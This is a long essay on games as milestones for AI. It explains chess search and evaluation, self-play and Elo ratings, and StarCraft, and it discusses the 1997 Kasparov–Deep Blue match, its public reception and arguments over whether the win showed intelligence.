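# Deep Blue, StarCraft and the choice of games as milestones for artificial intelligence

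## Chess, real-time strategy games and how machines play them

Researchers have used games to test artificial intelligence (AI) since the first electronic computers. A milestone game is one in which people take a machine's victory over strong humans as a sign of wider progress in AI. Chess is the best-known case. In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. Researchers then moved on to the board game Go, as Plaat recounts in *Learning to Play* (2020), and later to StarCraft. StarCraft is a real-time strategy (RTS) game, in which players gather resources, build bases and command armies simultaneously instead of taking turns.

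This history raises three questions: how people interpreted Deep Blue, whether and in what sense StarCraft is harder than chess, and what winning a milestone game should show about a machine. The answers depend on how machines play games and why people thought chess was a good test.

### Why chess

Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, wrote one of the first designs for a chess program while working at Bell Telephone Laboratories. He gave four reasons for starting with chess in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). The moves and the goal, checkmate, are sharply defined. The game is neither trivial nor hopelessly difficult. Its separate squares and moves suit a digital computer. Finally, people generally believe that skilful chess requires thinking, so a machine that played well would force them either to admit that a machine can think or to narrow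 what they mean by "thinking". Shannon added in *A Chess-Playing Machine* (1950), an article for a wider public, that a match against a human opponent would clearly measure the machine's ability.

Shannon thought that computer chess was perhaps of no practical importance, but he hoped that solving it would help with problems such as routing telephone calls, translating between languages, making decisions in simplified military operations and orchestrating a melody. The case for chess therefore rested from the start on the prediction that its techniques would carry over to other problems.

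Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, who wrote some of the earliest AI programs, made a stronger claim in 1958. They suggested that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor", a line that Ensmenger (2011) quotes in *Is Chess the Drosophila of AI?* The title comes from a more modest comparison. In 1965, as Plaat notes, the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed because its generations are short. Geneticists hope to learn about heredity in general from the fly, but they don't consider it the core of biology. Similarly, a researcher can accept Kronrod's comparison and work on chess for decades without accepting the claim by Newell, Shaw and Simon.

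Arthur Samuel, who worked at IBM on a program for checkers (draughts), was closer to Kronrod's view. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, which he published in 1959, lists what makes an activity suitable for studying machine learning. There should be no known procedure that guarantees a win or a draw. The activity needs definite rules and a definite goal, with at least one intermediate goal that helps towards it. There should be existing knowledge against which to test the machine's progress, and many people should know the activity so that they can follow what the program does. Samuel preferred checkers to chess because its simpler rules let him concentrate more on learning. His criteria describe an activity that is convenient for research, and they don't imply that a machine that wins at checkers will be good at anything else.

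### Search and the evaluation function

Most chess programs, from Shannon's design to Deep Blue, have two main parts. The search works out sequences of possible moves and replies before the program chooses a move. The evaluation function scores how good a position is for a player.

Shannon offered an evaluation function as an illustration. For each of several features, the program subtracts Black's count from White's, multiplies the difference by a weight, and adds up the results:

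f = w₁(n₁ − n₁′) + w₂(n₂ − n₂′) + …

Here n is White's count of a feature, n′ is Black's, and w is the weight. A pawn has a weight of 1, a knight or a bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The king has 200, more than everything else combined, so that the program puts checkmate above any other gain. Each doubled, backward or isolated pawn subtracts 0.5 from its owner's score, and each legal move adds 0.1. Suppose White has a rook where Black has a bishop, a difference of 5 − 3 = 2. White also has one more isolated pawn than Black, which subtracts 0.5, and ten more legal moves, which add 1. The position scores 2.5, so White is ahead by about two and a half pawns. Shannon took the piece values from the experience of chess players and called the weights for pawn weaknesses and legal moves rough estimates of his own.

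To choose a move, the program looks ahead and applies the function to the positions it reaches. Plaat works through a very small example where the player to move has two possible moves and the opponent has two replies to each. The first three resulting positions score 3, 6 and 2. Suppose the fourth scores 9, and call the player to move White.

| White's move | Black's reply | Score for White |
|---|---|---|
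| A | first | 3 |
| A | second | 6 |
| B | first | 2 |
| B | second | 9 |

The program works backwards from the scores. After move A, Black will choose the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth 3. After move B, Black will choose the position that scores 2, so B is worth 2. White therefore does best with A. Move B could lead to the highest score in the table, 9, but only if Black made a mistake. Programmers call this procedure minimax, because it alternates between the minimum of the opponent's options and the maximum of the player's own. For longer sequences, the program repeats these two steps level by level until it reaches the current position on the board.

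The program can skip the fourth score. Once it has found that A guarantees 3 and that Black can hold B to 2, nothing behind Black's other reply can make B the better choice. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, avoids examining one position out of four here and far more in a large tree. Plaat calculates that in the best case a program needs to examine only about a thousand final positions instead of a million, so it can look twice as far ahead in the same time.

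Even so, no computer can search chess to the end. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so there are about a thousand combinations of one move and one reply. Three moves by each side lead to about 10⁹ final positions. A machine that evaluated one position per microsecond, a speed he called very optimistic, would need more than 16 minutes per move to search that far. A whole game of 40 moves by each side has some 10¹²⁰ variations, and the same machine would take over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

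The program needs an evaluation function because its search has to stop early, but the function doesn't account for the moves that follow. If White captures a queen and Black is about to recapture, a simple count puts White nine pawns ahead even though the position is level. Shannon therefore wanted the machine to follow captures and checks until the position became quiet, and only then score it. He also wanted it to skip pointless lines, as people do. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud over a position, and in the example Shannon reports, the master considered 16 variations and 44 positions in all. Shannon still argued that a computer should rely more on calculation than a human does, because it is fast and accurate but poor at recognising patterns.

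### Self-play and the Elo rating

Shannon considered it a chief weakness of his design that the machine would not learn from its mistakes and that only a programmer could improve it. Samuel addressed this problem in checkers with self-play, training a program by having it play against versions of itself. His program acted as two players. Alpha adjusted the weights in its evaluation function after every move, while Beta kept the same weights throughout a game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights, so Alpha faced a stronger opponent in the next game. If Alpha lost, it received a black mark, and after a set number of these, usually three, the program drastically changed Alpha's weights on the assumption that they were on the wrong track. Samuel still supplied the list of features from which the program chose.

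AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, needs no such list. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) gave it the rules of the game and a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, initially set at random. For any position, the network produces a probability for each move and a forecast v of the result. The program plays both sides of a game, and at every turn it searches mainly the continuations that the network rates highly. After the game, it records the result z as +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training then brings the network's move probabilities closer to the moves that the search preferred and reduces the squared error (z − v)². A forecast of +0.2 before a loss gives an error of (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44, whereas a forecast of −0.9 would give 0.01. The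 program then repeats the cycle with the changed network.

After four hours of training, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, a leading chess program whose evaluation function human experts had designed by hand. Those four hours involved a great deal of computation, because 5,000 of Google's specialised processors were generating games in parallel. The fully trained AlphaZero lost none of the games in a 100-game match against Stockfish. Silver and colleagues also used the method for Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but trained a separate copy for each game. The method is therefore general, but each trained program is a specialist system, meaning one built or trained for a single game.

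Researchers usually state the strength of such programs as Elo ratings, which can be used to compute the expected score between two players. The physicist Arpad Elo devised the system. In chess, by Plaat's rough guide, a beginner has about 800 points, a middling player 1600 and a professional 2400. The Irish Chess Union's *Basic Rating Formulae* give the expected score in one game as E = 1/(1 + 10^(D/400)), where D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. For a player rated 2600 facing one rated 2400, D is −200, 10^(−0.5) is about 0.32, and E is 1/1.32, or about 0.76. The official table of the international chess federation, FIDE (2023), gives the same figure. A draw counts as half a point, so 0.76 is not quite the probability of winning. A player with 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses in 100 games would average that score. After each game, the rating changes in proportion to the difference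 between the actual and expected scores. With the factor of 10 that FIDE applies to players of this class, the favourite gains 2.4 points for a win and loses 7.6 for a defeat. Only differences between ratings are meaningful, and only among players connected by a chain of games, so an Elo rating in chess does not measure strength in StarCraft.

### A game of StarCraft

A StarCraft player begins with one main building and a few workers on a map that may take several screens to cross. The workers gather two resources, minerals and Vespene gas, which the player can spend on more workers, on buildings that produce soldiers or unlock stronger ones, or on research that improves existing units. Spending on one of these delays the others. Extra workers can gather the resources for a larger army later, but an opponent who has spent everything on soldiers may attack before that army exists, an opening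 that players call a rush.

StarCraft players struggle to tell whether a rush is coming because they cannot see the opponent's base. They see enemy units only near their own units and buildings, and what they call the fog of war hides the rest. They send scouts and guess from a few glimpsed buildings what army the opponent will produce. Chess players see the whole board, whereas StarCraft players have imperfect information, meaning that they cannot see everything that matters to the game.

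If neither side falls early, both expand by setting up bases near fresh minerals. They place defences and try to fight where the terrain helps them, such as at a narrow passage or on high ground, which units below cannot see. A player can control up to 200 units. When two armies meet, each player has to pull back damaged units, choose targets and surround the enemy within seconds, while still giving orders to the bases at home. Players call the handling of single units *micro* and the running of the economy and production *macro*. Often, the player who loses the last battle lacks the resources to replace the army. The winner then destroys the remaining buildings, unless the loser has already conceded.

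In StarCraft, both players act at once, many actions take time to complete, and the game continues while a player thinks. Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues, in *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft*, point out that the game advances 24 times a second, so the situation can change every 42 milliseconds, while a chess player may have several minutes for one move. Speed is therefore a skill, usually measured in actions per minute (APM), the rate at which a player issues commands; 300 APM means five commands every second. Ontañón and colleagues estimate that a player switches between ways of handling a single unit about every second, between tactics about every 30 seconds, and between strategies about every three minutes.

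StarCraft can refer to either of two games, which reports on AI do not always distinguish. Blizzard Entertainment released *StarCraft: Brood War* in 1998 and its sequel, *StarCraft II*, in 2010. Both have the same three sides, or "races": the versatile Terrans, the Protoss with few but strong units, and the Zerg with many cheap ones. The sequel has different units and easier controls. A *Brood War* player can select at most twelve units at a time, a limit that *StarCraft II* removed, so the same army takes fewer commands to move. A bot, a program that plays a video game by itself, cannot switch from one game to the other without new work. Comparisons with chess draw on evidence from both games. The familiar estimate of at least 10¹⁶⁸⁵ possible situations is for *Brood War*, whereas AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that beat professional players in 2018, played *StarCraft II*.

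## The 1997 match and the public reaction

Kasparov beat IBM's chess machines twice before he lost to one. In 1989 he won both games against Deep Thought, an early version of Deep Blue. *Mind over Machine* (Hoekenga, 2007) quotes him as saying afterwards that if a computer could beat the world champion, it could also read the best books, write the best plays and know everything about history, literature and people. He thought that was impossible. Like Newell, Shaw and Simon, he was treating chess as a stand-in for the whole of human intellect, so by his own reasoning a defeat would mean a great deal.

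### Philadelphia, 1996

Kasparov lost the first game of their next match, six games in Philadelphia in February 1996. Late in the game he was attacking Deep Blue's king when the machine used two moves to go after a stray pawn. Charles Krauthammer's *Be Afraid* (1997) later explained that no human would have dared to do this. Deep Blue had calculated that its pieces would get back just in time to prevent checkmate, and the extra pawn won the game. It was the first time a computer had beaten a reigning champion at normal tournament speed. Time's *Kasparov Deep Blue Funk* called the event "species-defining" and noted that the New York Times had put it on page A32.

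Kasparov won game 2 and drew the next two. "I'm exhausted - I'm dead," he told reporters after game 4, according to a report that The Canadian Encyclopedia reprints as *Chess Master Beats Computer*. IBM's team turned down his offer of a draw in game 5 and lost. In game 6 he slowly gained space until Deep Blue's pieces were stuck in a corner with hardly a useful move left. He won the match 4–2. Fischer (2026) writes in *30 years ago* that Kasparov at times made the supercomputer look like "little more than a competent beginner".

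IBM's team had 15 months to prepare for the rematch. They redesigned the hardware, doubled its speed, and brought in grandmasters (four, according to Sports Illustrated's *Technology Tangled Up in Blue* (1997)) to find the machine's weaknesses. Three months before the match, it was still unreliable. The programmer Joe Hoane recalled in *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997) that it had begun to detect an extra queen that wasn't on the board. IBM's own history of the project also lists "methods to disguise the computer's strategy" among the improvements.

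### New York, 1997

The rematch took place on the 35th floor of the Equitable Center in Manhattan, on a set built for television to look like a professor's study. A member of IBM's team sat opposite Kasparov, typed in his moves and played Deep Blue's replies on the board. The winner would receive $700,000 and the loser $400,000.

| Game | May 1997 | White | Moves | Result | Score, Kasparov–Deep Blue |
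|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | Kasparov | 45 | Kasparov won | 1–0 |
| 2 | 4 | Deep Blue | 45 | Deep Blue won | 1–1 |
| 3 | 6 | Kasparov | 48 | Draw | 1½–1½ |
| 4 | 7 | Deep Blue | 56 | Draw | 2–2 |
| 5 | 10 | Kasparov | 49 | Draw | 2½–2½ |
| 6 | 11 | Deep Blue | 19 | Deep Blue won | 2½–3½ |

Kasparov won game 1 comfortably and said that the computer had played just as he expected. He planned to avoid open fights, in which the machine could outcalculate him, and to prepare attacks slowly behind his own pawns. Computers had usually played aimlessly in such positions because they had no immediate threat to calculate.

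In game 2 Kasparov got the kind of position he wanted, with pawns blocking most of the board, but Deep Blue didn't play aimlessly. He then offered it two pawns, which it could have won with a queen move, and he expected a computer to take them. Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and put a bishop in front of Kasparov's central pawn, which stopped the counterattack he had hoped for. Kasparov resigned eight moves later because he could see no way to save the game. Deep Blue's last moves had left its king exposed, however, and by the next day chess fans on the internet had concluded that Kasparov could have forced a draw by perpetual check, an endless series of checks from which the king cannot escape.

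Kasparov opened game 3 by moving his queen's pawn a single square, hoping that an unusual opening would make the machine's store of prepared moves useless. The move was so rare at this level that the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan, who was commentating, asked what they should call it. "The computer has caused Garry to act in strange ways," replied his colleague Mike Valvo, according to a newspaper report that Afflictor reproduces under the title *The Computer Has Caused Garry To Act In Strange Ways*. Kasparov had good chances in games 3, 4 and 5, but all three were draws. In game 5 he had a pawn about to become a queen when Deep Blue moved its king up the board and forced perpetual check. Analysts later found that he had missed a win a few moves earlier.

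Game 6 lasted about an hour. On his seventh move Kasparov pushed a pawn too early in a well-known opening, and Deep Blue gave up a knight for a powerful attack. Grandmasters had already played this sacrifice against each other, and in Krauthammer's account the machine had the reply stored in memory. Krauthammer thought Kasparov had mixed up the order of his moves. According to Standpoint, Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chess chips, suggested in his book *Behind Deep Blue* that Kasparov had bet that a computer wouldn't give up a piece for an attack whose outcome it couldn't calculate. Kasparov later gave a similar explanation, but on the day he said, "I lost my fighting spirit," as Weber (1997) reported in *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*.

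Deep Blue won by a small margin. By the Elo formula, 3½ points out of 6 correspond to an advantage of about 60 rating points, and six games are far too few to establish a difference of that size. If Kasparov had found the draw in game 2 and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have ended 3–3. The match did show that a computer could compete evenly with the best player in the world at tournament speed, which was still uncertain after their 1996 match.

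### The dispute over human help

Kasparov became suspicious in game 2. He couldn't believe that a machine had passed up two pawns for a quiet bishop move, and he hinted that a person had intervened. Asked about it, he recalled Diego Maradona's goal against England in 1986, which the footballer had scored with his hand and attributed to "the hand of God". Kasparov demanded printouts of the machine's logs, which recorded the moves it had examined, and after game 5 he asked the arbiter to keep them sealed until the match ended.

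IBM refused to hand over the logs during the match. Joel Benjamin, one of the grandmasters on its team, later defended the refusal, saying that nobody would expect a human player to explain his strategy to his opponent and list every variation he had considered in the middle of a match. According to Hoekenga, IBM gave Kasparov the printouts the day after the match ended, and it later published the logs on the internet. They didn't satisfy him, because they listed the lines the machine had considered without explaining why it had chosen one of them. Murray Campbell, another of Deep Blue's builders, said when asked about a particular move that the search ran through many billions of possibilities and that "you can never know for sure exactly why it did what it did".

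There is no good evidence that anyone interfered during a game. The journalist William Saletan (1997), who collected twenty kinds of reaction for the online magazine Slate, thought the charge of cheating made no sense. He wrote that a printout from game 2 explained the surprising choice: Deep Blue had searched further ahead, and the quiet move came out better than the obvious one. A grandmaster secretly choosing the moves would also have been unlikely to expose the king and allow a draw at the end of the game, though this doesn't rule out help with a single move. Still, Kasparov could not check any of this at the board. IBM could have given him a way to do so, for example by having the arbiter hold the logs from the first day without showing them to either side.

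Much of the human help was publicly known. Grandmasters had tested the machine, pointed out its mistakes and supplied its openings, and the programmers had adjusted it in response. Tom Halfhill of the computer magazine Byte asked whether Kasparov had lost to a computer or to "a team of engineers and grand masters who beat the game clock", in an article that Middleton (1998) reposted in *Kasparov v. Deep Blue revisited*. His question is about who deserves the credit, not about cheating, and it arises for any program that people prepare for a particular opponent.

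Kasparov had a better case when he complained about unequal preparation. IBM's team could study his whole career, and he protested that they had filled the machine with knowledge of his games. He had mainly the 1996 match to study, which a weaker version of Deep Blue had played. Viswanathan Anand, one of the world's leading players, pointed out that those games were less useful than they seemed, because humans "can't change their style drastically like computers". Saletan replied that Kasparov's advisers had prepared him for Deep Blue in the same way. But they hadn't seen the machine's recent games, and by IBM's own account its builders were trying to disguise its play. A human challenger for the title would normally have had a public record of recent games.

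IBM was Kasparov's opponent, but it also organised the match, paid the prizes and ran the publicity. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society of computer scientists, officiated. IBM spent about $5 million on the machine and the match together, Saletan reports, while marketing analysts valued the publicity at about $150 million. IBM's share price reached a record the day after game 6. In an article for Time a couple of weeks later, Kasparov called the atmosphere hostile and said that competition had overshadowed science. An aide announced that Kasparov would challenge the machine again within months. He wanted more rest between games, printouts of the machine's calculations and a sponsor other than IBM.

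IBM declined a third match and ended the project. The machine kept running for several years, despite reports that IBM had taken it apart, and later went to the Smithsonian in Washington. IBM's refusal doesn't support the charge of cheating, since the company had just won $150 million worth of publicity and had little to gain from another match. It also meant that nobody learned whether Kasparov could have adapted to the new machine, as he had to the old one after losing game 1 in Philadelphia.

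### Alarm, celebration and ridicule

The most famous expression of alarm appeared before the match. Newsweek put Kasparov on its cover with the words "The Brain's Last Stand", called him "the hope of humanity" and asked its readers whose side they were on. The idea that he was playing for the human race therefore came before the result. Newspaper reporters used the same idea when he lost, and Weber's report for the New York Times began with Deep Blue unseating humanity, "at least temporarily", as the best chess player on the planet.

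Krauthammer's *Be Afraid*, which ran in the Weekly Standard two weeks after the match, is the most carefully argued of the alarmed articles. He dismissed game 6 as a blunder that showed very little. Game 2 frightened him because the machine had played like a human in a position where calculation was supposed to be of little use, and had passed what he called a Turing test for chess. Yet Hoane had said that the programmers put no effort into imitating human thought. Krauthammer argued that brains had presumably acquired intuition in a similar way, as evolution added neurons, and he saw no reason in principle why silicon could not do the same. He also stressed Campbell's admission that nobody could say exactly why Deep Blue chose its moves. Its processors worked in parallel and exchanged results in a slightly different order each time, so the same position could lead to a different move on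 another day. Krauthammer thought a machine whose makers could no longer follow its decisions was likely to grow beyond their control.

Krauthammer's timetable was much less dramatic than his title. He thought a more general machine intelligence might take decades, and self-awareness and independent will a few centuries more. He was almost cheerful in a later column about Kasparov's match against the program Fritz, writing that people could still outsmart machines even if they couldn't outcalculate them.

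Other writers had more ordinary worries. Steven Levy of Newsweek connected the match with voice-mail menus, Windows error messages and jobs lost to automation. Saletan made fun of a Los Angeles Times editorial that reassured readers that Deep Blue couldn't get a joke or contemplate justice. He replied that nobody wins promotion by contemplating justice, and that AT&T had eliminated 85 percent of its telephone operators with the help of computers far less intelligent than the operators. His argument doesn't depend on whether Deep Blue was intelligent, a question that commentators immediately began discussing at length.

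IBM had good reason to reassure people. C. J. Tan, who led the Deep Blue team, said that the victory showed "what technology can do for man", and the company presented the machine as a human achievement. Some outsiders were just as hopeful, including John Arquilla, a professor at the US Naval Postgraduate School, who foresaw in *What Deep Blue Taught Kasparov* (1997) a harmonious relationship in which computers would spur people to greater creativity. Chess programmers had waited decades for this, and the Deep Blue team collected a $100,000 prize that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin had established in 1980 for the first program to beat a world champion. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997), Schaeffer and Plaat, who both worked on computer chess, wrote that their community was privileged to have witnessed the match. At the University of Alberta, where Campbell had studied, Lake (1997)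 told readers that Deep Blue was nothing like HAL, the computer in the film *2001*, but that they should be impressed.

Few of these researchers were surprised, because they had watched chess programs gain on the best humans year after year, and most had assumed that a computer would eventually win. The engineer Daniel Hillis, a pioneer of the parallel computing that Deep Blue used, wrote in Newsweek that "life goes on" and that being the best at chess evidently wasn't such a definitive part of being human.

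Halfhill asked, less politely, "What's the big deal?", since computers had been beating people at all kinds of games for years. In *Into the Deep Blue Yonder* (1997), the philosopher Tim van Gelder was puzzled that one more defeat had held the world's attention, when people lose to pocket chess machines, arcade games and bridge programs thousands of times a day and no one notices. Part of the answer must be that the loser was Kasparov, and part that chess had a reputation that arcade games lacked. Prospect's *The Next Move* blamed superstition. People had credited the computer with brilliance and with playing like a god, though it deserved human attributes no more than "a storm cloud or a chainsaw" did.

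Many chess players admired Deep Blue and wanted to play it. Grandmasters watching game 2 said they would have taken it for one of the great human players if they hadn't known it was a computer. Anatoly Karpov, the former champion and Kasparov's old rival, asked for the chance to "uphold the honor of mankind's chess players", and Susan Polgar, the women's world champion, said she would beat it with "woman's intuition". IBM accepted neither offer, but both imply that Karpov and Polgar thought Kasparov had played below his strength, or at least that the machine could still be beaten.

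### What the public thought

Many people followed the match. About 500 watched each game on large screens in the basement of the building, more than 300 reporters attended, and CNN broadcast hourly updates. Saletan reports 4 million internet visitors, a large number for 1997, but doesn't explain how they were counted. IBM's publicity staff claimed over three billion "impressions", each meaning one person seeing or hearing about Deep Blue once. Somebody who read about the match in a newspaper and then heard a late-night comedian joke about it would count twice, so the total is not the number of people reached. Three years later, a marketing survey rated Deep Blue about level with Batman as a celebrity, and slightly above the television host Larry King.

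These figures don't measure what people thought of the result. No opinion poll on the question seems to survive from May 1997, and there is little other evidence. The spectators clearly supported Kasparov. They ignored IBM's team at the press conferences until it won a game, and they gave Kasparov a standing ovation even after he lost the match. Chris Garcia, who worked at the Computer Museum in Boston, told Hoekenga that people there talked about nothing else, and that they accepted the machine would win one day but hoped it wouldn't happen yet.

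Comments on the internet were calmer than the newspaper columns. Saletan found that many visitors to IBM's website decided after the match that chess was a poor test of intelligence because it has so few pieces and such clear rules. Others took comfort from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had called chess a mere "computation", though a Los Angeles Times reporter noted that he had said the same of law and economics. The commenters did not sound terrified. Their comments are the nearest thing to direct evidence of how the public reacted, but people who went online in 1997 to discuss a chess match were hardly typical.

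Hoekenga's claim that the American public found the moment frightening is based mostly on magazine covers, headlines and columns. These show what editors expected to sell and what columnists felt, and the columnists disagreed with one another. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, told Hoekenga ten years after the match that he remembered the coverage differently, as a rush of articles telling readers not to worry that computers might be able to think. It is safer to say that the match fascinated people and that most of those watching wanted the human to win.

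### Kasparov's later views

Kasparov's reaction was inconsistent from the start. At the press conference after game 6, he apologised for his play and promised to tear Deep Blue "to pieces" if it would play real chess. Yet he also said that its win that day "was justified", as quoted in *Computers checkmate human brain* in the Minnesota Daily, a student newspaper. In a documentary a few years later, he still suspected IBM and described how a person could have helped the machine.

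Kasparov changed his mind about the match while writing *Deep Thinking*, his 2017 book about it. Reviewing the games gave him more respect for IBM's team and a lower opinion of the chess, both his own and Deep Blue's. He now answered no when asked whether the machine had cheated, though he still thought that IBM had betrayed fair competition in its determination to win. He also wrote, in a passage quoted in a review in The Wall Street Journal (2017), that smarter programs on faster machines were bound to beat the champion by around 2000. In his view, humans dominate such contests for thousands of years, machines compete weakly for a few decades, the two struggle for a few years, and then the contest is over. He reached this view in hindsight. When an interviewer asked whether he had gone into the 1997 match believing that humans were still superior, he replied, "Yes. Most likely", according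 to ChessBase's *Garry Kasparov on chess tech Trump and Putin*. He added that Deep Blue was no great success by the standards of today's programs, and that he had failed to understand how much a machine's consistency would matter.

By then Kasparov was writing articles with titles such as *There's No Shame in Losing to a Machine* (Kasparov, 2017), and the headline of a Wired interview, *Garry Kasparov Has Made Peace With AI* (2020), sums up the change. He gave his fullest recent account of machine intelligence in a 2026 interview with Damir Marusic of the Washington Post. A Greek version, Skai.gr's *Garry Kasparov on What the Visionaries of Artificial Intelligence Don't Understand* (2026), had appeared by 1 July. In August, Frederic Friedel, who had been on Kasparov's team in 1997, published excerpts for chess players with his own comments in *Kasparov on machine intelligence* (2026).

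Marusic asked whether recent progress had made Kasparov revise the claim in *Deep Thinking* that human and machine intelligence differ in kind. Kasparov said the past six months had made him more confident of it. He appealed to Moravec's paradox, which says that things people find hard, such as calculation and chess, are fairly easy for machines, while a toddler's skills, such as walking or picking up an object, are very hard to automate. He also mentioned recognising faces, which is a poor example in 2026 because ordinary phones can do it. He attributed AI's progress mainly to faster computers and doubted that speed would be enough. He admitted that he had no final answer to what intelligence is, but said that people who predict superintelligence don't have one either. He thought the danger came from people, who "still have a monopoly on evil", and that machines amplify both good and bad.

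In 1989, Kasparov thought that a machine able to beat the world champion would be able to do almost anything a human mind can do. He now counts chess among the easy things, which is nearly the opposite view. This also makes his own defeat easier to live with. But he had reason to change his mind, since Deep Blue beat him without being able to do other things people do, such as write a play.

Kasparov wrote about the match again in September 2026, in *A Machine Beat Me at Chess. I'm Still Rooting for AI*. He found predictions that AI will soon end the world theatrical and short on detail, and he wanted democratic leaders to argue for the technology as President Kennedy had argued for going to the moon. He described himself as the first knowledge worker to lose a job to a machine in the AI era. But he kept his world title, which was not at stake in the match, and played professionally until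 2005.

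## Did Deep Blue's win show intelligence?

People who took the win as a sign of machine intelligence usually relied on a short argument, whether or not they spelled it out:

1. Playing chess at the level of a world champion requires intelligence.
2. Deep Blue played chess at that level.
3. Therefore Deep Blue was intelligent.

The conclusion follows from the premises, as long as "intelligence" means the same thing throughout. Many critics denied that champion chess requires intelligence. The philosopher John Searle denied that Deep Blue had even played chess, at least in the sense that Kasparov had. Both objections are based on what went on inside the machine.

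### How Deep Blue chose a move

In *Deep Blue*, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built the machine, attribute its victory to more than speed. The factors they list include a chip that could search chess positions by itself, many such chips working in parallel, a search that went deeper along selected lines, and a complex evaluation function.

In the opening, Deep Blue often did not need to search. Grandmasters had prepared an opening book of about 4,000 positions for it, and a summary of some 700,000 grandmaster games helped guide its choice in other early positions. Near the end of a game, it could look up the result of any position with five or fewer pieces, and of many with six.

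Deep Blue relied on search for the rest of the game. It ran on 30 linked computers, each with a general-purpose processor and 16 custom chess chips, for a total of 480 chess chips. The general-purpose processors searched the first few moves of each line and passed the resulting positions to the chips. Each chip could generate legal moves, detect repeated positions, apply alpha-beta pruning and score a position on its own. The general-purpose processors were IBM P2SCs, according to slides from Hot Chips, a conference on processor design, although popular accounts often call them PowerPC 604s. The difference matters little because the chess chips provided most of the computing power (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*).

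The slides give Deep Blue's average speed as 200 million positions a second, or 36 billion in three minutes, roughly the time for one move at tournament speed. With Shannon's estimate of 30 legal moves per position, that is enough to search every continuation for only about seven moves, counting White's and Black's separately. Alpha-beta pruning can at best double that depth to about 14. Deep Blue typically looked six to eight moves ahead for each side, or 12 to 16 counted separately, which is about as far as the method allows.

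Deep Blue searched further along lines in which a move forced the opponent's reply, for example by giving check. This takes little extra computation, because a check with only one legal answer adds a single position to the search, while a quiet move adds about 30. Some of these lines reached 20 moves or more by each side. Journalists who reported that the machine could see forty moves ahead were probably counting each side's moves separately.

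The evaluation function scored the position at the end of each line. It had about 8,000 parts, many of which applied only in special situations. The programmers first estimated many of the weights, such as how much a safe king is worth compared with extra space in the centre, from thousands of games between masters. They then tuned the program by hand with the help of the grandmaster Joel Benjamin.

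At first, Hsu simply wanted to see what would happen if he made a machine like Belle, a leading chess computer of the early 1980s, about a thousand times faster. The slides on the final design describe chip speed as "secondary". By then, the aim was to give the chip every evaluation term from the chess books, plus terms for every known weakness of chess computers. Deep Blue therefore combined extremely fast calculation with a great deal of chess knowledge, nearly all of it supplied by people.

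### Did Deep Blue play chess?

Searle, who taught at Berkeley, set out his objection in The New York Review of Books in April 1999, in a review of a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He wrote that Kasparov was consciously looking at a chessboard, planning his strategy and no doubt thinking about earlier matches and what a defeat would mean. Searle argued that nothing remotely like this happened inside Deep Blue. It processed symbols that meant something only to its programmers, and the same symbols could have stood for baseball plays or dance steps.

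To support this, Searle adapted his Chinese Room, a thought experiment he had published in 1980. A man who doesn't know how to play chess sits in a locked room. People outside pass him symbols that represent chess positions, though he doesn't know this. He looks them up in a rule book and passes back the symbols it prescribes. If the book is good enough, he wins, and the people outside conclude that he understands chess, although he doesn't. Searle argued that if following the program doesn't make the man understand chess, it can't make a computer understand it either.

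Kurzweil replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the man is only the central processor of a larger system. He thought the understanding belonged to the whole system, including the program and the billions of notes the man would need, just as Kurzweil understood English although none of his neurons did. Searle answered that the man fails to understand because he has no way to get from the symbols to what they mean, and that the whole system has no way either.

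No chess match could settle this dispute, because Searle's argument applies to every program, even one that taught itself chess and won every game. The argument is therefore little help in judging what this particular win showed.

Searle also accepted a second sense of "intelligent", in which people may call a chess machine or a pocket calculator more intelligent than a person because it gets better results. He considered this a metaphor, harmless as long as nobody takes it as a claim about psychology. But it is the sense that matters for a milestone game, because the prediction was always about results. Shannon hoped that chess techniques would help to route telephone calls, which doesn't require conscious equipment. Judged by results, Deep Blue did play chess at champion level, as far as six games can show.

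### Does champion chess require intelligence?

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program that could only play chess would be able to beat everyone at it. He thought a program that strong would have general intelligence and a temperament, and might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

This prediction failed more clearly than most about AI. Between Kasparov's two matches with Deep Blue, the computer scientist Ernest Davis pointed out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that the machine contained surprisingly little knowledge even of chess. It could only produce an extraordinarily good next move. It couldn't define checkmate or determine whether a bishop on a black square would ever stand on a white one. (It won't, because bishops move diagonally.)

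Davis still thought Hofstadter was right on a deeper point, the value of abstraction. Kasparov had won in 1996 by stepping back from the game, working out where the machine was weak and exploiting it. Davis added that this ability would remain immensely valuable even if a later program could withstand it at chess, as Deep Blue did the following year. That is a sensible view of reasoning in general, but it gives up the claim that winning at chess requires abstraction, since Deep Blue won the rematch without it.

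Hofstadter had changed his mind by February 1996. "I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times, in an article that The Spokesman-Review also ran under the title *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. He now believed that a chess player could bypass deep thinking, just as one can fly without flapping one's wings, though he did not conclude that Kasparov was a shallow thinker.

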